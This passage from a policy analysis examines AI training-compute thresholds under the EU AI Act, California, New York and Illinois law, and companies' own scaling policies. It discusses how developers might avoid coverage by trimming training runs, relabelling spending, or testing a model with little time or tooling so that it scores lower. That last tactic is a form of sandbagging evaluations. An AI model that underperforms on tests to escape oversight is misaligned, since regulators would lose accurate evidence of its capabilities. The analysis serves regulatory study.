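A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that a provider may learn this before training ends. For example, a developer that plans to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations knows long before then that its model will pass the threshold.

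The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can try to show that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. It has to prove its case. If it must notify before training ends, it has to rely partly on predictions, since it can't yet test the finished model.

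Technology's Legal Edge explains that a provider can't rebut the presumption by showing that it has reduced a systemic risk through suitable measures. If two models are equally capable, both providers have the extra duties, even if one model has strong protections against misuse and the other has none. The rule makes sense because officials need those duties to check whether the protections work. It also means that a developer near the threshold can escape the duties by making its model less capable but not by making it safer.

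Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties either. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model reached the compute threshold. A provider therefore takes a risk if it does nothing while waiting for the decision, even if it expects to win.

When the leading developer moves further ahead, a rival about to notify the Commission of a new model may benefit more than one whose model already has the extra duties. Under Article 52, a provider can argue against classification when it notifies the Commission. The provider of a designated model can also ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but the article sets out no similar reassessment for a model that the Commission classified because of its compute.

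The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A provider that fails to persuade the Commission about what "most advanced" means could challenge the Commission's interpretation in court.

### What coverage costs

Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also:

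- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from some of the paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

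For a developer that obeys the law, the cost of coverage depends mainly on how much the duties add to its existing work, rather than on the possible fine. A large developer may already do most of the required testing for its own reasons, so the duties might add little. For a smaller developer that has never organised such tests, the duties could be a large part of the cost of releasing a model. Followers may therefore have more to gain than leaders from avoiding coverage.

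### When the leader moves ahead

Suppose officials could measure capability with a single score and treated every model within 10 points of the best as one of the most advanced. The leading firm's model scores 150 and a rival's scores 145, so both firms have the extra duties. The leading firm then releases a model that scores 165. The cut-off rises from 140 to 155, and the rival no longer has the extra duties, although its model hasn't changed.

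The table compares this with a rule that bans models scoring more than 10 points below the best, much as Japan bases its appliance standards on the best product.

| | Leader at 150 | Leader at 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 140 | 155 |
| Leader, coverage rule | Has extra duties | Has extra duties |
| Follower at 145, coverage rule | Has extra duties | No extra duties |
| Leader, minimum standard | Complies | Complies |
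| Follower at 145, minimum standard | Complies | Must improve or withdraw |

The leading developer stays covered whether it advances or holds back, as it would under a rule based on the largest training run. It would escape only if another developer overtook it by more than 10 points, and few companies would accept falling that far behind to save on testing.

The leader could still keep the follower covered by releasing a model that scores no more than 155, which is 10 points less than it could achieve. Suppose the duties cost the follower €20 million a year, and the leader gains a quarter of that because the follower has less to spend on research. The leader would gain €5 million a year, but it would probably lose far more in sales if customers choose whichever model is best.

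The follower has a better reason to limit its model. With the leader at 165, a model that scores 154 has no extra duties. Suppose each additional point would earn the follower €5 million a year, and the duties would cost €30 million. A model that scores 158 would earn €20 million more than one that scores 154, which would not cover the cost of the duties. The follower's model would have to score 160 to break even.

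If many developers were in this position, their models would probably bunch just below 155, with few between 155 and 160. This would be hard to detect because so few developers are near the frontier. Japan's car makers offered well over a thousand versions a year, which is why the clusters at the weight boundaries were so clear.

A follower could also leave its model unchanged and test it in a way that lowers its score. AI models often score higher with more time or better tools. A provider that wants to show it is behind could give its own model little of either and compare the result with the leader's best published score. The Commission can guard against this by testing both models under the same conditions, but it would need the staff and access to do so.

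The reference model may also be hard to identify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they are put on the market. If a developer built a model scoring 180 and kept it in the laboratory, the reference would arguably stay at 165. Releasing the model to a few chosen customers would be a harder case, since the Act may treat even free supply to European businesses as putting it on the market.

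If the leader withdrew its 165-point model and the next best model scored 150, the follower, with a score of 145, might have the duties again. But the Act refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, so officials could argue that a withdrawn model's score still counts.

The more serious objection to a relative test is that a model doesn't become safer when someone else builds a better one. If a model that scores 145 can help criminals break into hospital computers, it can still do so after the leading model reaches 165. Criminals may still use the weaker model if the better one's developer guards it more carefully. A fixed capability threshold would still cover the weaker model.

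### Why European followers don't drop out so easily

Under the Act, a follower whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations keeps its duties when the leader advances, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. The Act has no 10-point rule, so the Commission may decide that a model 20 points behind the leader is still one of the most advanced. It may also designate the model because it has millions of users.

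This discretion makes it risky for a follower to hold back. In the example, a developer that releases a 154-point model instead of a 158-point one gives up €20 million a year in the hope that officials will exempt it. But they might put the cut-off at 150, which would leave the developer with both the duties and a weaker model.

Because the threshold is a fixed number, developers can also avoid the presumption by using less training compute. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could cut it by a tenth and end just below the threshold. The resulting model may be only slightly worse, since 10% more compute usually improves a model only a little. The developer might still face the extra obligations, because the Commission could designate the model anyway.

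The method of estimating training compute also matters close to the threshold. The European Commission describes two methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's design. If the first gives 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the second gives 9.8 × 10²⁴, a provider would prefer the second because it falls below the threshold.

A company that modifies another developer's model faces a different threshold. According to the European Commission, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ without becoming the provider, which is twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. The more compute the original took, the more others can use to modify it without taking on a provider's duties, although the original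 developer keeps its own duties.

### When one firm adopts a costly safeguard

The leading firm's progress in safety could have the opposite effect from its progress in capability. If one firm adopts a better safeguard and officials come to expect it, every other covered firm may have to do more. This is closer to how a minimum standard for appliances works.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main guide to what officials expect. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, about two months late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must satisfy the Commission that it complies in some other way. The Code's expectations could therefore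 affect firms that never signed it.

The Act requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Code's safety chapter also refers to state-of-the-art safety measures. The term could mean the best any firm has done or the best the industry has generally accepted, and the difference matters to a firm deciding whether to try something new.

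Suppose a leading developer pays outside specialists €10 million to spend three months attacking its model before release. The same work would cost a competitor with fewer contacts and less experience €25 million. The competitor has to spend that much if "the state of the art" means the best that any firm has done, but it can wait until the method becomes common if the term means accepted practice.

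A strict reading could discourage the leading company from trying the safeguard. The company might want three months of testing for one unusually risky model, but fear that officials would expect the same for every later release. It could avoid this by testing less or by keeping quiet about its tests. Soviet factory managers had a similar reason not to exceed their plans.

Alternatively, the leader could publicise the safeguard to raise its rival's costs. Many AI safeguards suit this strategy for the same reason that DuPont's substitutes for CFCs did. Preventing a model from helping with cyberattacks, for example, mostly protects people who aren't the developer's customers, so a competitor that has to add the same protection may not be able to charge for it. Businesses will often pay for safeguards that protect their own data, so those safeguards suit the strategy less well.

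But a safeguard used by one firm doesn't automatically become mandatory for the rest. An evaluation method that only one company uses is hardly "standardised". The Act also requires the risk measures in codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks, and the codes' reporting commitments to reflect differences in providers' size and capacity. One firm's success mainly shows that a safeguard is practical, as Honda's engine showed that a cleaner car was possible. Officials still have to decide whether other firms can reasonably adopt the safeguard.

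Companies can influence that decision directly, because the Act lets officials invite providers to help draw up the codes, much as American manufacturers helped to propose the washing-machine standards. A firm can argue for its own method to become normal practice or, if it finds another firm's method too expensive, argue that the method doesn't suit other models.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos shows how this might happen. The company gave only selected partners access to the model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. It said it wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. If a competitor later released an equally capable model to everyone at once, officials could reasonably ask why it hadn't taken the same precaution. However, guidance on reducing systemic risk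 already suggests staged access, as the same article notes, so Anthropic's decision isn't an example of one firm creating a new duty.

The two effects of a leader's progress can also combine. Suppose the leader releases its 165-point model with a new safeguard that costs €20 million to copy. A follower at 145 points might escape both the new safeguard and its old duties. The leader's closest competitor, at 158, would stay covered and might have to pay the €20 million. The burden would then fall on the firm the leader has most reason to worry about.

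The Code's references to comparably safe models already on the market could have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer can avoid some testing by showing that its new model is no riskier than one already on sale. If officials have accepted one model with a risk score of 3 and another with a score of 7, the developer of a model scoring 6 would compare it with the one scoring 7, so the most lenient decision so far would matter more than the best safeguard.

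Such comparisons could also weaken protection gradually. If officials treat models within half a point of each other as comparable, a developer could justify a model scoring 7.5 by comparing it with the one scoring 7, and a later model scoring 8 by comparing it with the one scoring 7.5. Officials could prevent this by always comparing new models with one that went through a full assessment. Developers would find it easiest to compare new models with their own earlier ones, since they rarely know enough about a competitor's. This would limit how much one firm's release helps another, but it would give established developers an advantage over newcomers with no earlier model.

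### The dispute over 10²⁵

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Like the old American limits on supercomputer exports, the threshold stays fixed until a review updates it to reflect the market.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while larger training runs are a reason to raise it. Suppose a developer can now match a 10²⁵-operation model from 2023 with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. To catch the same capabilities, the threshold would have to fall to 2 × 10²⁴. But if the leading models are now trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models would have to rise. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising the threshold because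 it compares models with the most advanced ones. Someone mainly worried about what a model can do, however many better ones exist, would favour lowering it.

Political pressure has favoured a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Act already lets providers contest it, so the experts presumably wanted a fuller procedure.

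Raising the threshold would affect firms much as an advance by the leader would. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, a developer that used 4 × 10²⁵ operations would no longer face the presumption, while one that used 5 × 10²⁶ still would. Followers should therefore favour an increase more than leaders do. The governments' stated concern for local firms fits this pattern, but it doesn't show that any firm had adjusted a model to influence the threshold. An increase would also have a public benefit, because officials with limited staff can look more closely at the most capable models if fewer others are covered.

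The Commission has moved slowly. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September. By February 2026, it had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and given lower priority to revising the other criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

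The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which revised the Act in July, left the threshold at 10²⁵. If the Commission later changed it, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would normally have three months to object before the change took effect. Either could extend that period by another three months. Unless both approved it early, a change proposed in August 2026 couldn't take effect before November.

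This delay gives developers notice of a change, which they need because they plan large training runs well in advance. It may also give some a reason to wait. A developer about to offer a 4 × 10²⁵ model in Europe might postpone it for a few months if an increase in the threshold to 10²⁶ seemed certain. It would be waiting for an easier rule, whereas the Japanese television makers were trying to influence one.

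### How providers have responded so far

Firms' clearest public response has been whether they signed the Code. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Meta still has to obey the Act but has chosen to show compliance another way.

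In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, for information about their safety and security measures. It was reviewing their replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, and receiving a request doesn't mean that a company broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments.

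None of these events shows that the Commission has designated a model. A company may sign the safety chapter because it expects to have a covered model, and a model may be covered by the compute presumption alone, without being designated. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be the best place to check whether a model has been designated. The Commission's FAQ explains how designation works but doesn't name any designated models.

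These responses also don't show that a developer has deliberately kept a model below 10²⁵ operations or behind the leader. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because a developer can plan a smaller training run and give cost as the reason. The Commission is better placed to detect it, since providers that contest their classification have to supply evidence about their models. If many of them reported scores just far enough below the leader's to support an exemption, officials could test the models themselves and ask whether the developers had stronger unreleased versions.

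## Training-compute thresholds in the United States and proposals to tie them to the frontier

The European Commission can compare one AI model with another, but California, New York and Illinois use a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A competitor's release can't change whether a model meets that definition, but it could lead the states to change the threshold, because all three laws require officials to report regularly on whether the rules need updating.

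### The laws that use 10²⁶

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model released in 2024 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so no model on the market reached the main threshold for almost all of the time the order was in force. By April 2025, two public models had passed 10²⁶.

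The California Legislature adopted the same figure in *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later training of the same model. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ for later training, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. The law applies once a developer starts a run it intends to take past the threshold, so stopping just short wouldn't clearly exempt the developer.

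Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company can't avoid this requirement by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

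New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶ figure with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

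Under the abandoned cost test, the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold would have risen as chips improved, without any official changing the rule. If an H100 chip runs at 40% of its rated speed and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million and meets both of New York's original conditions. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $70 million and fall outside the law. A developer would then need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million.

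Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. The table compares the three laws, using the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
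| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; risk plans and audits January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Official review | Yearly, first due by January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly from January 2029 |

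### What a yearly review can do to a fixed number

California's review is the most specific. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must do the same for the definition of a frontier developer, and an update could exclude companies that have fallen behind.

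Suppose the department takes "the frontier" to mean anything above a tenth of the largest training run, and the legislature always accepts its advice. If the largest run is 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold becomes 2 × 10²⁶. If the largest run is 6 × 10²⁷ a year later, the threshold rises to 6 × 10²⁶. A company whose best model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations has duties in the first year and none in the second. Although the law would always contain a fixed number, the threshold would in effect follow the largest training run after a delay.

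The real process is looser, since the legislature can ignore the department. The law also directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether it will have duties. A threshold that changes every January makes the last of these hard to achieve, because a developer that begins a six-month training run in October would have to guess which threshold will apply when it finishes.

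The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the leaders, which favours raising the threshold as training runs grow. But it acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too. A department concerned about those risks might keep the threshold unchanged even after the leaders' training runs had far exceeded it.

New York and Illinois require less than California. Their agencies must publish yearly reports that include recommended changes to the law, "if any". A separate Illinois bill, *SB3312* (2026), would have directed the state's technology department to review definitions and standards, much as California's law does.

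Such reviews can change the metric as well as the level of the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from three academic and policy leaders, advised policymakers to be ready to change both. Being able to replace the metric would help if training compute stopped being a useful guide to risk, but it would also give companies more to argue about, and the California department must take the industry's views into account. For a company just above the threshold, making its case to the department would be much cheaper than redesigning a training run.

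### A cut-off at a tenth of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold would allow these adjustments without new legislation. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator could reset the threshold every three months to a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

If the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the cut-off is 5 × 10²⁵, half the American states' fixed threshold of 10²⁶. A run of 10²⁷ operations would raise the cut-off to the states' threshold from the next period.

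The cut-off can rise but never fall, because the largest run to date remains the largest until someone exceeds it. A developer that starts a run below the cut-off therefore knows the run will stay below it, however long training takes, provided it sticks to the planned amount of compute. This removes some of the uncertainty that a yearly review would create. A run that starts above the cut-off may also become exempt by the time it finishes.

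A regulator can also make the range wider or narrower. Kumar and Manning varied it in steps of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three), so their narrowest rule covers models trained with at least about a third as much compute as the largest run. The cut-offs below assume a largest run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Smallest covered run, as a share of the largest | Cut-off | Median forecast of new models covered each year, 2025–2028 |
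|---|---:|---:|
| About 1/3 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6–8 |
| 1/10 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 14–16 |
| About 1/32 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 20–24 |

### How many models each rule would cover

Kumar and Manning give running totals for fixed thresholds but yearly figures for relative ones. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives a rough comparison.

| New models covered in | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Within a tenth of the largest run |
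|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

On these figures, a one-tenth rule would have covered twice as many new models as the American threshold in 2025, but would cover less than half as many as that threshold by 2028. A company that expected to be well behind the leaders in 2028 would prefer the one-tenth rule, even if that rule had applied to it earlier.

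Lawmakers could achieve much the same result by occasionally raising a fixed threshold. The forecast is for about 17 new models above 10²⁷ in 2028. If the states raised their threshold to that level at the start of the year, they would cover nearly the same number of new models as the one-tenth rule, and developers would have to adjust to only one change. The relative rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on lawmakers acting in time.

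The forecasts are uncertain, with a 90% range of 7 to 35 models for the one-tenth rule in 2028. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts fell within its ranges. But they had built the method using data from those same years, so this was an easy test. The actual number of models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run also varied widely, with 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023. The median forecast looks steady partly because it averages over many possible futures.

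The relative rule keeps the number of covered models steady only if the leading developers keep making larger training runs. The model's median for 2024 is 31, about twice the later figures. Kumar and Manning attribute the difference to that year's largest run, for GPT-4o, which was smaller than Gemini Ultra's the year before. When the largest runs stop growing, other developers catch up and more of their models fall within the rule's range. A regulator that chose this rule to limit its workload could therefore have the most models to oversee when growth in training compute slows.

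The early counts don't yet provide much evidence about the forecast for the American threshold. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations and two above 10²⁶. The forecast was for seven above 10²⁶ by the end of that year, with a range of 3 to 11. The counts also come from a database of notable models by the research group Epoch AI, which is more likely to miss smaller models than those near the frontier.

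The number of regulated companies grows more slowly than the number of models, because a leading developer may release several large models a year. The states therefore have less work than one would expect from the forecasts. One risk plan can cover all of a company's frontier models, although each new model still needs its own report.

### Percentiles and company size

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, criticised fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She suggested dynamic thresholds, such as a percentile of the models released each year. If developers released 200 models in a year and the rule covered the top 5%, it would apply to the ten trained with the most compute.

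A threshold set at a percentile of models gives the leading developer much less influence over the cut-off than one set as a share of the largest training run. If the leader triples its compute, a cut-off at one-tenth of the largest run also triples, while a rule covering the top ten of 200 models still applies to the same ten.

But a percentile depends on how many models officials count. If a leading company released 100 small models, the total would rise from 200 to 300, and the top 5% would include 15 models instead of ten. The rule would then cover five more large models, perhaps those of the company's competitors. Because small models cost very little to train, this would be a cheap way to raise rivals' costs. Officials could prevent it by counting only models above a fixed size, or only each developer's largest one.

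A percentile threshold also covers the same share of models whether all of them are dangerous or none are. It suits a regulator that can examine only a certain number of models, but the regulator can't use it to tell which capabilities are safe.

Another proposal is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development. A company would have the same duties whether it trained one huge model or several smaller ones, so it could not avoid them by shrinking a single training run. The rule could also cover risks from how a company uses its models internally or protects its secrets.

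The three state laws impose no duties on a company with $10 billion in revenue if it has never started a training run meant to exceed 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that raised $2 billion and trained a model with far more computation than that before selling anything would be a frontier developer, but it wouldn't need a risk plan because it had no revenue. A spending test would cover both companies.

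Companies would find it harder to hold down research spending than the compute used for one model, because a company that cuts its whole research budget will probably fall behind. But spending is easier to relabel. A company near the limit might record some engineers' salaries as product support, and officials would need access to its accounts to challenge this. A spending threshold would also have to rise over time if it were meant to cover only the leading companies.

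### Looking for developers that trained less

If a developer used less compute to avoid a law, it would be difficult to prove. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with fewer operations than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released that February. The smaller run might look suspicious because several governments were writing rules about compute at the time.

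There are good commercial explanations for this. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI was getting more from the later stages of training, which it could develop faster on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI probably wasn't trying to avoid an American law, because the federal order was no longer in force when it released GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and California's governor didn't sign SB 53 until September. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would probably have covered both models. If GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶ operations, as outside estimates suggest, OpenAI would also have remained a frontier developer under California's law. It could at most have avoided that law's duties for GPT-5 itself.

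Complying with the state laws also costs little compared with a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and a developer is unlikely to give up a much better model to avoid publishing a report. California accepts the required information as part of a larger document, such as the technical descriptions that many developers already publish with their models, and its fines are at most $1 million per violation.

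But a developer planning a run just over the threshold could cut it from 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations to 9.9 × 10²⁵ with little effect on the model, so even light duties might be worth avoiding. Any bunching caused by these laws should therefore appear just below 10²⁶, most likely among companies without another frontier model.

The forecasts suggest that it would be hard to detect developers trimming their training runs to stay below 10²⁶ operations. They imply about 15 new models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ in 2026. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only one or two would fall between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Three developers trimming their runs would raise that to four or five. Chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in fifteen, so a single year's data could hardly show whether developers were trimming. The American fuel-tax study, by comparison, had 249 car models right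 at a notch.

Measurement is a bigger problem. Car makers report fuel economy to a tenth of a mile per gallon, whereas outsiders often have to infer training compute from incomplete information about chips, training time or model size. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations might be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶, so a cluster of models just below the threshold would not show up in the data. Estimates can also create a false cluster, because analysts who are unsure tend to choose round numbers.

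To find bunching, researchers would need developers' own records of each model's total compute, accurate to within a few per cent. They would want several years of data from before and after the laws took effect, including data on models that developers made smaller than planned. Planning documents would be especially useful because they could show that a developer had intended a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and why it chose a smaller one. If a state later moved its threshold and the bunching moved too, that would be strong evidence that developers were responding to the threshold, as a similar shift was with Japanese cars.

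The new laws won't make training-compute figures public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires developers to publish their reports, whereas the EU has them disclose information directly to regulators. But the California reports cover details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and don't have to state training compute. New York and Illinois require the same basic contents. A state could instead collect the figures confidentially and publish only the number of models in each compute range.

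### When a smaller run makes a better model

GPT-5 also illustrates the main objection to compute thresholds, that the relation between compute and capability changes as methods improve. If an older model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a better one used 6 × 10²⁵, a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only the weaker model. Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. Developers could also deliberately avoid a threshold by using training methods that need less compute or that a rule doesn't fully count.

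A one-tenth rule works better in this example. With the largest run at 3 × 10²⁶, the cut-off would be 3 × 10²⁵, so the rule would cover both models. It could still cover a developer that matched the leader with much less compute. But if better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20, the new model would fall below this cut-off too, and the cut-off wouldn't drop to include it.

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute as a first filter, think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since regulators can use both. They also want more research on *effective compute*, which adjusts the number of operations for better methods. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶. But developers keep many of their techniques secret, so officials might have to rely on companies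 to report how much their methods had improved.

The defence of a threshold as a first filter is stronger when the threshold is low. If the filter flags a harmless model, officials lose some time testing it, but if it misses a dangerous one, they may never test it. A threshold near the size of the largest training runs saves more effort but is more likely to miss dangerous models, and such misses become more common as smaller runs produce better models.

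California's law also addresses the capabilities of models above the compute threshold, but it leaves much of the judgment to the developer. A large developer's risk plan must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law doesn't set the level of these risk thresholds, so the company chooses how capable a model must be before stronger precautions apply.

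## AI companies' own thresholds and their clauses about competitors

AI companies were writing their own risk thresholds before California required large developers to publish them. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI has a similar Preparedness Framework. A company with such a policy chooses the threshold, tests its own models against it, and can revise it. Both companies have also written clauses that let them change their own requirements in response to what a competitor does.

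### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A company's framework describes a dangerous ability, a way of testing for it, and the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic runs programs that screen for dangerous content, pays outsiders to find ways around the screening, and tightens its security.

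A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold or if the company had added the required safeguards. This made a model that fell short of the threshold easier to release than one that reached it.

The result of a test depends on how hard the tester tries. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while one who allows ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its tests in 2024 left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason before it answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

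### Clauses that depend on rivals

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, includes a footnote about competitors. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed or came close to a capability threshold without suitable safeguards.

OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's. OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the EU,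 but says the framework is still the foundation of its approach.

Japan's Top Runner programme takes its standard from the best product on the market, whereas these clauses refer to the least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than the rival, if the clause's other conditions allowed it. A third company with the same clause could cite the same rival and lower its safeguards too.

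Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped an earlier commitment to pause training. The original policy implied that the company would do so "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as PC Gamer quotes it. An appendix on competitors now describes when the company will delay.

The main clauses apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The table gives the commitments in version 3.4, which are the same as in April's version 3.1.

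| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
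| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither commitment to delay in the table applies if one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. The commitments also don't apply if Anthropic can't find out how far behind its competitors are, because it must delay only when the evidence is clear. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

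Anthropic can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a follower's progress can free the leader. This is the opposite of a coverage rule based on the best model, under which the leader's progress can free a follower from its duties. A competitor that wanted to keep Anthropic waiting would try to look further behind than it was, but that would be hard to do while telling customers and investors how good its models were.

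The last row resembles a voluntary Top Runner standard for safeguards. It would be a poor way for a competitor to raise Anthropic's costs, because Anthropic has not committed to copying a safeguard that would cost it much more than it cost the competitor.

### Risk compared with what is already available

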